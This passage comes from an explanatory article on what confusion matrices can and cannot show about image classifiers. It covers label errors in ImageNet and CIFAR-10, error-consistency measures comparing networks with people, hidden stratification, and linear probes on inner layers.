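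If the bound for gender is tilted as well, a rotation comes first. The two steps are

$$R = \begin{bmatrix} \cos\phi & -\sin\phi \\ \sin\phi & \cos\phi \end{bmatrix}, \qquad S = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & -1/\tan\omega \\ 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix}$$

where $\phi$ is the angle that brings the gender bound onto the horizontal axis and $\omega$ is the angle between the two bounds. In the example $\phi$ is 0 and $-1/\tan\omega$ is 0.5. Any pair of tilted straight bounds can be straightened like this, so the matrix can never prove that a decision bound was tilted.

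Only some perceptual failures, however, have an equivalent in which perception is separable. Thomas and Silbert (2014) narrowed that special case further in *Technical clarification to Silbert and Thomas (2013)*. So we can sometimes infer from the counts that perception is involved, provided the clouds are Gaussian and the bounds are straight.

### Would more people help?

*General Recognition Theory with Individual Differences* (Soto, Vucovich and colleagues, 2015) proposes solving the problem by analysing several people together. The model assumes "universal perception", meaning that everyone has the same basic arrangement of clouds, though people can differ in attention and decision bounds. If two people's bounds tilt differently, no single rotation and shear will straighten both. Each person adds 12 free counts and 6 parameters, and everyone shares another 16 parameters, so the method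 needs at least three people.

Soto, Vucovich and colleagues applied it to four faces, made from two identities and two expressions. Expression affected how people perceived identity, but not the reverse. They also found tilted decision bounds in both directions and suggested that differences in how people decide might explain why earlier face studies disagreed.

Silbert and Thomas replied in 2016 that the data allow a separate rotation and shear for each person. These transformations give everyone straight bounds and make the clouds differ from person to person, without changing any predicted matrix. Silbert and Thomas distinguish identifiability from testability. A model's parameters are identifiable if, assuming the model is right, different values predict different data. An assumption is testable if dropping it would change the predictions. Assuming universal perception makes the tilt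 of the bounds identifiable, but the same matrices cannot test that assumption. There is also some reason to doubt it, because earlier studies of speech and faces had found that the slant of the clouds varied considerably between people.

Silbert and Thomas left open that other tasks might supply the missing evidence. Researchers still use the framework to separate perception from decision, as in *Face Shape and Motion Are Perceptually Separable*, and Ashby and Wenger devote much of a handbook chapter, *Statistical Decision Theory*, to the theory. The 2016 objection still applies, because if matrices of this type are the only evidence, the separation depends on an assumption about perception that can't be tested with them.

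### Which assumptions suit an image classifier?

The similarity-choice formula closely resembles softmax, the usual way of turning class scores into probabilities. Softmax raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum, so a bias $b_j$ in the decision layer becomes a factor $e^{b_j}$, which plays the same role as $\beta_j$. The remaining factor depends on the activations and weights, so it varies from picture to picture, and nothing in ordinary training makes it symmetric. The classifier also picks the class with the highest score, whereas the choice model treats each answer as a random draw.

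Symmetric similarity is the most doubtful assumption. A single one-way confusion, such as flatfish labelled as man, doesn't contradict it, because a bias towards "man" can explain the difference. But suppose a network labels some A pictures as B, some B pictures as C and some C pictures as A, with almost no errors in the opposite direction. No set of biases can explain this, since B would need a larger bias than A, C a larger one than B, and A a larger one than C. Background cues could easily cause such a pattern if some pictures of each class had the usual background of the next.

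Even when the choice model fits the counts, it can suggest the wrong cause. It would give a strong bias towards B for all three invented classifiers, which share a matrix, although only one errs by falling back on a default answer. A similar problem arises when one class varies more than another. If shirts and T-shirts are placed along a line, with their averages 1 unit either side of the boundary and a spread of 1.2 for shirts and 0.8 for T-shirts, about 20% of shirts and 11% of T-shirts fall on the wrong side. The model would then give a bias towards "T-shirt" of about 1.5, although the only difference is that shirts vary more.

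The choice model also assumes that ruling out one answer leaves the ratio between the others unchanged. Luce called this the independence of irrelevant alternatives, and *Measuring IIA Violations in Similarity Choices with Bayesian Models* (2025) discusses two popular models of similarity judgments that inherit it. The small fox example violates this assumption, because the network labelled no fox as a cat but would label one as a cat if "dog" were ruled out.

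General recognition theory suits a network better in some respects. The boundary between two classes really is flat in the space of activations, because the decision layer only adds up weighted features. But the theory's noise has no direct counterpart in a network, since an ordinary classifier gives the same picture the same label every time. The theory's cloud would have to represent the different pictures of a class instead, spread over perhaps 2,048 dimensions, and we have no reason to expect that cloud to be Gaussian.

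A developer can guarantee even universal perception, which is hard to check in people, by training several decision layers on one fixed feature extractor, so that they all receive the same activations. But a developer who can do this can also record the activations and read the weights directly, and doesn't need to infer the activations from the errors.

All these models also assume that the experimenter knows the right answer. Miller and Nicely knew it because the talkers read from a prepared list. But the "true" class of a photograph is usually a label that somebody chose after looking at it, and that label may be wrong.

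## Which confusions come from the labels and the dataset?

Images can be counted in an off-diagonal cell even when the network has recognised what is in them. How often this happens depends partly on how people chose the labels. The makers of ImageNet searched the internet for pictures of each class, then asked people whether each picture showed that class. Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) point out in *Are we done with ImageNet?* that a label can seem right until one sees a better one. For instance, one picture of a school bus is labelled "passenger car".

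### Wrong labels

*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) shows an ImageNet photograph of a suspension bridge labeled "pier". A network that predicts "suspension bridge" is right, but the matrix counts this as a pier mistaken for a suspension bridge.

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) looked for label errors with an algorithm that flags an image when a classifier assigns another class a much higher probability than the given label. Five online workers then checked each flagged image. They could pick the given label, the algorithm's suggestion, both or neither, and the image counted as a label error if fewer than three picked the given label.

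| Result of the check | ImageNet (50,000 images) | CIFAR-10 (10,000 images) |
|---|---|---|
| Given label was right | 2,524 | 221 |
| Suggested label was right | 1,428 | 18 |
| Both were right | 597 | 0 |
| Neither was right | 293 | 4 |
| No majority | 598 | 32 |
| **Flagged in total** | **5,440** | **275** |

By this standard, 5.8% of the ImageNet images and 0.5% of the CIFAR-10 images had label errors. The true shares are probably higher, because nobody checked the images that the algorithm did not flag. But the given label was right for 46% of the flagged ImageNet images and 80% of the flagged CIFAR-10 images, so a network prediction that differs from the label is weak evidence that the label is wrong.

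Volkov and colleagues published the newest full audit. Seven trained annotators relabelled all 50,000 validation images from scratch, drawing a box around every object that people immediately notice. They found that about 12% of the original labels are wrong. They found only other ImageNet classes in 4,150 images and no ImageNet class in another 1,886. A second round of checking is still under way, and people may never agree on every label. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) compared this relabelling with the one by Beyer and colleagues and found that the two agree for only 86% of images on whether the original label is right.

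The network can be wrong even when the label is wrong too. On the 4,150 images that show only classes other than their label, the ten models that Volkov and colleagues tested were right 29% to 46% of the time. Wrong labels can also hide errors, because a network that learned from similar mistakes in the training set may reproduce them, which puts those images on the diagonal. The new labels raised the best network's accuracy by only 0.05 percentage points. It gained credit for naming objects that the old labels left out, but lost nearly as much where it had matched a wrong label.

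Training labels can cause errors directly. In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) found that 797 of ImageNet's validation images also appear in its training set, always with a different label. When they removed the training copies and retrained a ResNet-50, its accuracy on these images rose from 26.9% to 40.2%.

### Two names for the same thing

ImageNet has separate classes for "sunglass" and "sunglasses", and for "laptop" and "notebook". You can't tell from a picture which of the two names it was labeled with, so we can learn little about how the network works from a high count between them. Merging each pair into one class removes the problem.

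Merging works less well when one class contains the other. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (Peychev, Müller and colleagues, 2024) points out that every African elephant is a tusker, meaning an animal with tusks. It accepts the prediction "tusker" for a picture labelled "African elephant" but not the reverse, since a tusker might be a boar. Merging the two classes would count "African elephant" as a correct prediction for a picture of a boar.

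### Several objects in one picture

Another ImageNet photograph shows an ox, a barn and a fence, but its only label is "ox". A network that answers "barn" adds to the cell for oxen classified as barns, even though the two are easy to tell apart. A third of the validation images contain objects from more than one class, according to Volkov and colleagues. Peychev and colleagues examined 962 models and found that missing labels of this kind explain up to 60% of a model's errors.

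When a picture shows several objects, a network can learn which one the label is likely to name. Beyer and colleagues compared real networks with an imaginary one that recognises every object in a picture and names one at random. Among images of desktop computers, 87% also show a monitor and 78% a keyboard, so the imaginary network would match the original label only 29.9% of the time. Two of the best real networks matched it 71.1% of the time. A low count of confusions between "desktop computer" and "monitor" may mean only that a network has learned which name ImageNet tends to use for pictures of desks.

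### Pictures that people can't agree on

Some pictures don't contain enough information for anyone to be sure. Imagine 100 blurry pictures that all look the same, of which 60 show cats and 40 show dogs. The best possible classifier would answer "cat" every time and be wrong 40 times. This is irreducible error, the part of the error rate that no classifier could remove using these pictures. For a single picture $x$ it is

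$$1 - \max_c P(c \mid x)$$

or one minus the probability of the most likely class. All 40 errors are dogs labelled as cats, so even a perfect classifier can produce a lopsided matrix. Sharper photographs would reduce the error, but a better network would not.

To estimate these probabilities, one can ask many people to classify each picture. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, did this for the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, which measure only 32 by 32 pixels. Each of 2,571 people sorted 200 images into the ten classes, with an obvious picture after every 20 as an attention check. The resulting dataset, CIFAR-10H, contains 511,400 answers, about 51 per image, and excludes 14 people who did badly on the checks.

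The votes help to separate the causes of errors within a cell. Suppose a network classifies a picture labelled "cat" as "dog". If almost everyone voted "cat", the network made a mistake that people don't make. If the votes are split, the picture is hard, and if most people voted "dog", the label is suspect. Guo found that the most common vote differs from the label for 0.8% of the images.

In *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, Singh and Pakrashi (2026) compared the votes with the predictions of eight networks. In this table, "agree" means the answers were unanimous.

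| | Networks agree | Networks disagree | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People agree | 3,310 | 255 | 3,565 |
| People disagree | 5,044 | 1,391 | 6,435 |

In the 255 images at the top right, at least one network gave a label that no person chose. Blurry pictures can't account for these errors. But the networks disagreed more often on images that people also disagreed about (22%, compared with 7% of the others), and people's votes tended to split between similar classes, such as deer and horse or cat and dog.

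But the networks correctly classified most of the images that people disagreed about. They agreed on 5,044 of these images and were wrong about only eight. One reason is that a single dissenter among 51 people puts an image in the bottom row, and the average disagreement was only about what two dissenters would produce. People also disagree for reasons other than blur. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* describes a 2024 experiment in which people disagreed about an image of a cat in someone's arms, which doesn't look ambiguous. The votes are therefore only a rough guide to irreducible error.

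### What is left after the labels are fixed?

Vasudevan and colleagues reviewed all 676 apparent mistakes that ViT-3B, a large network, made on 20,000 ImageNet images. Earlier reviewers had already listed several acceptable labels for these images. A panel of five looked up unfamiliar classes, discussed disagreements and voted. They set aside 298 cases in which the prediction was right or unclear, or the label was faulty. In one, the network predicted "bagel" for an unbaked bagel labeled "dough".

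That left 378 mistakes. The panel attributed 64% to confusion between similar classes and 14% to objects outside ImageNet's list, such as a chinchilla that the network classified as a hamster. Another 14% came from misleading context and 8% from unusual examples of a class. About 41% of the mistakes were "major", meaning that a person who knew the classes would find them obviously wrong, such as labeling another picture of dough "jigsaw puzzle".

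Most pairs of confused classes came up only once or twice among these mistakes, and the most frequent pairs, such as American chameleon and green lizard, came up five times. When a strong network sorts pictures into 1,000 classes, most cells of the confusion matrix contain too few errors to show a pattern, so someone has to look at the pictures to find out why the network erred.

Peychev and colleagues automated the sorting to apply it to hundreds of models. Their program first removes errors due to overlapping classes and missing labels. It then checks whether the predicted and true classes belong to the same group of similar classes, and tests for the panel's other categories in turn. It attributes an error to context if the predicted class often appears in pictures with one of the true classes. If a network labels a person in a ski mask "ski", the error fits this rule, but the rule doesn't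 test whether the mask or the mountains behind it led to the answer. Of the 52 ViT-3B errors that the panel attributed to context, the program attributed only seven to it.

Guo used the new annotations by Volkov and colleagues to check how many of the remaining errors involve wrong labels. Among the images that one ResNet-50 got wrong, 28% had a wrong label, against 11.1% of all images. Among the 1,892 images that all 66 networks in one group got wrong, the share was 61%. These figures imply that all 66 networks missed about a fifth of the wrongly labelled images, but fewer than one in fifty of the others. Only 11% of the shared errors were correctly labelled images with a single labelled object that no network recognised. A developer who starts with the images that every network gets wrong will therefore mostly find wrong labels.

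### When one class is more common in training

A dataset can also cause errors when all its labels are right. If nine out of ten training pictures show dogs and the rest show wolves, a network learns that "dog" is usually the safer guess. Bayes' rule gives the size of this effect:

$$\log P(c \mid x) = \log P(x \mid c) + \log P(c) + \text{constant}$$

The first term on the right measures how well the picture fits class $c$, and the second measures how common that class is. Here the second term favours "dog" by $\log 9$, or about 2.2, so the classifier answers "wolf" only if the picture fits "wolf" more than nine times as well as "dog". A picture that fits "wolf" five times as well is still classified as "dog". The class frequencies therefore change the answer only for ambiguous pictures.

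The usual correction subtracts the logarithm of each class's training frequency from its score. *Long-Tailed Partial Label Learning via Dynamic Rebalancing* (2023) derives this rule for test sets with equal numbers of each class. To see how the correction changes a confusion matrix, suppose that pictures lie along a line from dog-like to wolf-like. Dogs average 1 unit to the dog-like side of the midpoint and wolves 1 unit to the wolf-like side, and both are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 unit.

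| | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Wolves labelled as dogs | 54% | 16% |
| Dogs labelled as wolves | 2% | 16% |
| Errors on 100 dogs and 100 wolves | 56 | 32 |
| Errors on 900 dogs and 100 wolves | 70 | 159 |

The correction moves counts from the dog column to the wolf column. It helps when the two animals are equally common in the test set, but more than doubles the errors when dogs are as common as they were in training. *Prior2Posterior* (2024) generalizes the correction by adding back the logarithm of each class's frequency in the test set. It also argues that a network's bias toward each class can differ from what the training frequencies imply, and estimates that bias from the network's own predictions.

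Before correction, the lopsided errors look like the response bias in the similarity-choice model, and in this example that is what they are. As with the three invented classifiers, though, a better matrix after correction doesn't prove that class frequency caused the errors. Sometimes the training set rules this cause out. Fashion-MNIST has 6,000 training pictures of every class, so frequency can't explain why a network labelled more shirts as T-shirts than T-shirts as shirts.

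### Does blaming the labels excuse the network?

Reviewing only a network's errors can raise its measured accuracy but never lower it. Vasudevan and colleagues acknowledge that they never looked at images where the models they reviewed had matched a wrong label. Their reviewers could also see the prediction and its score, and it is easier to find a bagel in a picture of dough after reading the word "bagel". The program by Peychev and colleagues can also understate how serious an error is, because it picks the least serious explanation when several fit.

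Guo measured how much lenient scoring can change accuracy on ImageNet-Hard, a collection of images that an earlier network had failed to classify. About half of the images come from ImageNet and so have new labels. When Guo accepted the new labels as well as the old ones, the best network's accuracy rose from 62.5% to 70.5%. Guo then left out pictures with no ImageNet class and accepted only classes that the annotators had found in the picture. On the remaining pictures, accuracy rose from 64.3% to 65.3%, a change small enough to be due to chance. Under this stricter rule, 26% of the network's former errors counted as correct, but 13% of its former correct answers counted as errors.

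Blind review, in which the reviewer doesn't see any model's predictions, removes one source of leniency. Guo had an annotator blindly review 200 images from ImageNet-A, another collection of pictures that networks had got wrong. The annotator could decide on 140 of them and found wrong labels in 10% of those, no more than in ImageNet as a whole. Wrong labels are therefore unlikely to explain most failures on those 140 images. It is less clear whether they explain the failures on the other 60. The annotator may also have missed some wrong labels, since in a test with known answers they missed four of 14, though they never rejected a correct one.

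Blinding alone doesn't help if reviewers see only the network's errors. A fairer check of a cell would mix its pictures with some from the diagonal, where the network's answer matched the label. For each picture, reviewers would see the original label and an alternative in random order, without being told which is which. They would then also catch pictures on the diagonal where the network had matched a wrong label.

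## What do records of individual images add?

A developer who records which images fall in each cell of a confusion matrix can check whether two classifiers with the same counts misclassify the same images, and can look for what the images in one cell have in common.

### Do two classifiers fail on the same pictures?

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy: quantifying trial-by-trial behaviour of CNNs and humans*, introduced a measure called error consistency. Two classifiers agree on a picture if both are right or both are wrong, whatever labels they give. Accurate classifiers often agree by chance, so the measure corrects for this:

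$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

If the classifiers have accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$, chance agreement is $p_1p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$.

Suppose a test set has 100 pictures, 50 of them cats. Two classifiers each label 20 cats as dogs and get the other 80 pictures right, so their confusion matrices are identical. If their errors were independent, the expected share of pictures that both get right or both get wrong would be 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. This is the chance agreement used to calculate κ, and the value of κ then depends on how many cats both classifiers mislabel.

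| Cats that both get wrong | Both right | Only one right | Observed agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 0 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 8 | 68 | 24 | 0.76 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 64 | 32 | 0.68 | 0 |
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 0.60 | −0.25 |

In the last row, κ is (0.60 − 0.68)/0.32 = −0.25, the lowest value that two classifiers with 80% accuracy can have.

The second row needs careful interpretation. If each classifier misclassified 20 of the 50 cats at random, they would have about eight of those cats in common, and κ would be 0.25 only because both misclassify cats more often than other animals, which the matrix already shows. κ calculated for the cats alone would be 0, so it helps to check whether a positive κ stays positive within one class.

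Geirhos and his co-authors applied the measure to pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. The average κ between two people was 0.331, but κ between a ResNet-50 and a person was only 0.068. CORnet-S, a network designed to resemble the primate visual system, agreed with people about as little (0.066), although it agreed closely with the ResNet-50 (0.711). The researchers conclude that people and these networks very likely use different strategies.

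The paper also argues that two systems must make consistent errors to have the same strategy. This holds for an ordinary classifier, which always gives the same picture the same label, but it holds less well for people. If every picture were equally hard and a person's errors came from lapses of attention, κ would be about 0 even between two sessions with the same person.

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) gives κ a more concrete meaning through a model in which one classifier copies whether the other is right or wrong on some images, and is right or wrong at random on the rest. If the two are equally accurate, κ is the share of images on which the first copies the second.

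When two classifiers differ in accuracy, the maximum possible κ is lower. A classifier that is right 90% of the time and one that is right 60% of the time can agree on at most 70% of pictures, which happens when the better classifier fails only where the other one does. Chance agreement is 58%, so κ can't exceed 0.12/0.42, or 0.29. If one classifier makes no errors, κ is 0 whatever errors the other makes.

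Small tests give noisy estimates of κ. Klein and colleagues found that even with 400 pictures, the 95% confidence interval can be about 0.2 wide. They recommend at least 1,000 pictures per classifier and an accuracy of around 75%. When they reanalysed a well-known comparison of 52 networks with people, the gap between people and networks remained, but every network's interval overlapped those of its neighbours in the ranking.

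### Hard pairs and hard pictures

The neuroscience paper *Large-Scale, High-Resolution Comparison of the Core Visual Object Recognition Behavior* (Rajalingham, Issa and colleagues, 2018) reports the largest test of whether systems that confuse the same classes also err on the same images. It compared people, rhesus monkeys and neural networks on 24 objects, such as zebras, dogs and camels. The researchers made 100 images of each object by placing a computer model of it, at a random position, size and angle, on a random photograph, so the background gave no clue to the object.

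Each trial showed a picture for a tenth of a second, followed by two objects to choose from. The 24 objects make 276 possible pairs. The researchers pooled 927,296 trials from 1,472 people online and collected 836,117 from five monkeys, which worked on tablets in their home cages. To test the networks, they replaced each network's last layer with a new decision layer trained on the 24 objects.

They scored each pair of objects by how well the viewer could tell them apart:

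$$d' = Z(\text{hit rate}) - Z(\text{false alarm rate})$$

Here $Z$ converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. For zebra against dog, the hit rate is the share of zebras labelled "zebra", and the false alarm rate is the share of dogs labelled "zebra". If these are 90% and 30%, $d'$ is about 1.81, the sum of 1.28 and 0.52 before those two values are rounded. Swapping the roles of zebra and dog gives the same $d'$, so the table of scores is symmetric.

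Unlike the raw counts in a confusion matrix, $d'$ does not show which of two classes is mislabeled more often. A viewer who mislabels 10% of zebras and 30% of dogs gets the same $d'$ as one who mislabels 18% of each. This helps when comparing how hard the pairs are, because a general preference for one answer does not affect the score. But the score also leaves out the imbalance that similarity could not fully explain for shirts and T-shirts.

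The researchers computed similar scores for 240 individual pictures, ten per object, and subtracted the object's average from each picture's score. This avoids the problem with the cats, where a hard class makes two classifiers look consistent. They then correlated each set of scores with the pooled human scores and adjusted for noise, so that an exact replica of the human pool would be expected to get 1.

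| Compared with the human pool | Pairs of objects | Pictures, against all other objects | Pictures, against each other object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five other people | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.77 |
| Five monkeys | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Networks | above 0.8 | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| Raw pixels | 0.41 | | |

The picture scores for networks are those of Inception-v3, the network whose results were closest to people's. The networks matched people at least as well as the monkeys did on object pairs, but much less well than the monkeys on individual pictures. A researcher with only the object-pair scores could have concluded that the networks recognise objects much as primates do.

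Rajalingham and colleagues tried several simple fixes for Inception-v3. They blurred the edges of pictures to imitate the eye, changed the decision layer, and trained the network further on 6.9 million artificial pictures. None of these made its results on individual pictures significantly more like people's. The object's size, position, angle or contrast didn't explain the differences either. Networks with other designs differed from people in largely the same way, which suggests the differences weren't random. Inception-v3 and those networks shared about 70% of the variation in their scores that human scores didn't explain.

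Some researchers still compare networks with people class by class. In *Exploring internal representations of self-supervised networks*, Kataoka, Nagano and Oizumi (2025) averaged the CIFAR-10H votes over all pictures of each class to get a human confusion matrix. They compared it with error matrices from networks trained without labels, and concluded that the networks' internal representations closely resemble human recognition patterns. Their network matrices are more closely tied to the activations than usual, because they classified each picture by comparing its activations with the average for each class. But Rajalingham's team also found a match between class averages in networks that failed on different pictures from people. CIFAR-10H keeps the votes for every picture, so the networks could also be compared with people picture by picture.

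Networks have improved greatly since 2018, but they have not become much more like people in which images they get wrong. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) tested 58 networks on images with six unusual distortions, such as mosaics made of other photographs, and collected 11,400 answers from 19 people in a laboratory. The best networks matched or beat the best people, but error consistency between networks and people ranged only from 0 to 0.4.

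Li and colleagues infer that the networks use different strategies from people, and suspect that some networks rely on background pixels. Different strategies are plausible, but part of the low agreement may arise because the maximum possible κ is lower when accuracies differ. A network that is more accurate than people can't share all their errors. The suspicion about background pixels needs other evidence, because κ doesn't depend on what is in the pictures.

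### Which wrong label did they give?

Error consistency treats all wrong labels alike. In *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems*, Xu, Bikakis and colleagues (2024) compare classifiers to students taking an exam. Two students who miss the same question may share a misunderstanding, but this is more likely if they also chose the same wrong answer. The paper's measure, misclassification agreement, is κ calculated from the labels that two classifiers gave to only those images both got wrong.

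Suppose two classifiers fail on the same 20 cats, and each labels ten of them "dog" and ten "fox". If they label the same ten "dog", misclassification agreement is 1. If one labels "dog" every cat that the other labels "fox", observed agreement is 0 and chance agreement is 0.5, so misclassification agreement is −1. In both cases the confusion matrices are identical and error consistency is 1.

The measure is unreliable when the classifiers have few errors in common. It also can't distinguish pictures within a single cell, because they all got the same wrong label.

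The 2024 paper also proposes a measure that needs no list of pictures. Class-level error distance, which later work calls class-level error divergence, removes the diagonal from two confusion matrices and turns the errors in each row into shares. It then compares the rows:

$$\text{CLED}(A,B) = \sum_i w_i\, \text{JSD}(\hat\pi_i^A, \hat\pi_i^B)$$

For true class $i$, $\hat\pi_i^A$ is classifier A's distribution of wrong labels and $w_i$ is the total number of errors the two classifiers made. JSD, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, is 0 when two distributions are equal and grows as they move apart. Removing the diagonal matters because two accurate classifiers have similar full matrices whatever errors they make. The measure works for old experiments that published only a matrix, or for two groups of viewers who saw different pictures. But like the matrix, it doesn't show which images were misclassified,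 so it is 0 for every pair of classifiers with identical counts, even if they erred on different images.

Xu and colleagues compared pairs of networks and found that all three measures generally, but not always, rose with the similarity of the networks' activations on the same dataset. On one set of difficult photographs, Inception's activations were unlike those of other networks of its general type. Misclassification agreement also showed this difference, but error consistency showed it less clearly. The comparison didn't include human brain activity, so it doesn't show whether the measures work equally well for comparing people with networks.

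In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) tested 31 networks on distorted pictures, which they grouped by how much each distortion lowered human accuracy. Overall, no network agreed with people nearly as closely as people agreed with each other. With mild distortions, convolutional networks, which build up a picture from small patches, made more human-like errors than vision transformers, a newer design, but with strong distortions the order reversed. A single κ averaged over easy and hard pictures would have hidden this reversal.

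The two measures also gave different results for pictures with very low contrast. People and networks often agreed on which pictures were too hard, but gave them different wrong labels. This fits better with the pictures having lost the information anyone would need than with the same feature misleading both people and networks. The paper also urges caution about agreement under mild distortions. Texture and shape usually go together, so a network that relies on texture can give the same answers as a person who relies on shape.

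### Splitting one cell into groups

Comparing classifiers can show that they differ, but a developer usually has one network and wants to know why it makes the errors counted in a particular cell. The obvious step is to look for groups of similar images among those errors.

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) describes a network that detects collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewed the network's errors and noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The researchers then labelled every collapsed lung in the test set as having a drain or not.

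They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a random X-ray with the condition gets a higher score than a random one without it. The AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without. The overall figure was high partly because 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set already had a drain. Patients without a drain most need a diagnosis, but a confusion matrix would count patients with and without a drain in the same row.

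The paper calls such unrecognised subgroups hidden stratification and tests two other ways to find them. The first is to label subgroups in advance, which works only for subgroups that somebody thought of. It showed that a network that found 98.1% of hip fractures found only 90.0% of subtle ones. The second is to have a program cluster the images of one class by their activations just before the decision layer, then compare the clusters' error rates. For collapsed lungs, 17% of the X-rays in the high-error cluster had a drain, against 84% in the low-error cluster. On a set of bone X-rays, the clusters hardly separated the known subgroups.

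Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, automated the search and added names. Their method has three steps:

1. A network trained on pictures and text assigns each picture a position in a space where related pictures and phrases lie close together.
2. A statistical model looks for groups of pictures that are close together in this space and also have similar true labels and predictions.
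3. The text half of the network supplies a description of each group.

The test of Domino used 1,235 problems, built from photographs, X-rays and recordings of brain activity, each with a known subgroup planted in it. In some, the subgroup was rare in the training data. In others, the class usually appeared with something else, as collapsed lungs do with drains, or the subgroup had many wrong labels. Domino found the planted subgroup in 36% of the problems, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods, and produced its exact name in 35%. It is a useful source of suggestions, but it will probably miss most subgroups.

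Clustering can also miss a cause of errors. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, a 2026 study, points out that training encourages networks to ignore irrelevant variation, such as differences between scanners, so groups based on activations may not show it. If a scanner quirk changes the prediction, it must leave some trace in the final activations, but the trace may be small compared with the differences between patients. Domino groups pictures by the activations of a different network, which may not respond to the quirk at all.

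### Why a group's name is still a guess

Suppose a program sorts the pictures of foxes that a network labelled as dogs into groups, and one group is called "fox on a lawn". The first check is whether lawns are more common among these errors than among the foxes the network labelled correctly. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026) makes this check part of its definition of an "error attribute", which requires that pictures with the attribute have a much higher error rate than pictures of the same class without it.

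Even a large difference can have another cause. In this invented example, each cell gives the number of foxes labelled as dogs.

| | On a lawn | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Distant foxes | 20 of 40 | 5 of 10 |
| Close foxes | 0 of 10 | 0 of 40 |
| **All foxes** | **20 of 50 (40%)** | **5 of 50 (10%)** |

The classifier mislabels half of the distant foxes and none of the close ones, whether or not they are on a lawn. The error rate is four times as high on lawns because people photographed most of the lawn foxes from far away. "Fox on a lawn" therefore passes the check even though the lawn itself makes no difference, and a developer who hadn't recorded distance would wrongly blame the lawn for the errors.

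The same doubt applies to the chest drains. The network may have learned to use the drain as evidence, which is how Oakden-Rayner and colleagues interpret the result. But patients without a drain may tend to have smaller collapses, which are harder to see. If so, even a network that ignored drains would show some of the gap. Erasing the drains from X-rays and running the network again would help separate these explanations.

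Even if the lawn does contribute to the errors, we can't learn how from the group's name. The training set may have had few foxes on lawns, many dogs on lawns, or foxes on lawns labeled "dog". More pictures of foxes on lawns would help in the first two cases, but in the third someone has to correct the labels.

*CB-SLICE* (2026) can narrow down the cause of errors in networks that first predict named concepts and then use them to choose the class. It separates groups of images in which the network got a concept wrong, such as missing a fox's pointed muzzle, from groups in which it got every concept right but the combination of concepts was rare. The method needs information from inside the network and a suitable list of concepts.

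### What would agreement on every picture leave open?

The three invented classifiers have the same confusion matrix, and each labelled 20 pictures of class A as B. Someone looking through classifier 2's errors would find background k in all 20 of these pictures and in none of the A pictures it labelled correctly. That pattern gives strong reason to suspect that the background caused the errors, and the matrix alone could not show it.

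Classifiers 1 and 3 are harder to tell apart. Both fail on pictures without mark a, so if they respond to the same mark, they give the same wrong label to the same 20 pictures, and their error consistency is 1. The margin is also the same, since B's score is 0.5 higher than A's in both. But classifier 1 errs because it responds to an appearance that A and B share, while classifier 3 errs because the pictures contain nothing it responds to, so its biases determine the label.

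Geirhos and his co-authors make the same point with Quicksort and Mergesort, two programs that sort any list into the same order by different steps. More pictures can expose a difference between classifiers 1 and 3, because a picture of a new object with the shared appearance would raise two scores in one classifier and none in the other. But no set of pictures can separate two networks that give the same output for every input. For the pair that He and colleagues built, the deciding evidence came from recording an internal unit.

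## Where inside the network do two classes come apart?

*Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* (Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues, 2017) presents a separate confusion matrix for each layer of an image classifier. Early layers separated broad groups of classes almost as well as the output layer did, but separating similar classes took later layers. An ordinary confusion matrix covers only the final output, so it can't show whether a network never separated maples from oaks or separated them in a middle layer and then lost the distinction.

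### How to make a matrix for an inner layer

An inner layer produces activations, not labels, so something has to turn the activations into labels before anyone can count errors. The usual tool is a linear probe, a simple classifier of the same form as the network's decision layer. For the activations $h_k$ of layer $k$, it computes the class probabilities

$$z_k = \text{softmax}(W_k h_k + b_k)$$

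Researchers record the activations for many labelled pictures and train the probe's weights $W_k$ and biases $b_k$ to predict the labels, leaving the network unchanged. They then run the probe on new pictures and count its answers for each true class.

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, use probes to measure how well a linear classifier can separate the classes at many points in a network. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the probe's error was 94% after the first of 16 blocks of layers, 77% after the eighth and 31% after the last. The error falls because the later blocks rearrange the information so that a weighted sum can separate the classes. They can't add information about the picture, because each block works from the output of the one before.

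Alsallakh's team also scored the probes by group, counting an answer as correct if it fell in the same group as the true class. Suppose an early probe labels 20 of 100 beagles as beagles, 70 as other dogs and 10 as something else. Its recall on beagles is 20% when scored by class and 90% when scored by group.

Classes that are separated in one layer don't always stay separated in later layers. For simple objects such as ping-pong balls, a probe on an intermediate layer of GoogLeNet was more accurate than the network's output. Alsallakh and colleagues also retrained AlexNet, an older network, with extra outputs that made its early layers sort pictures into broad groups. Its error on ImageNet fell from 42.6% to 34.3%. Training early layers to distinguish broad groups can help, but this doesn't show that the original network relied on the groups that the probes found.

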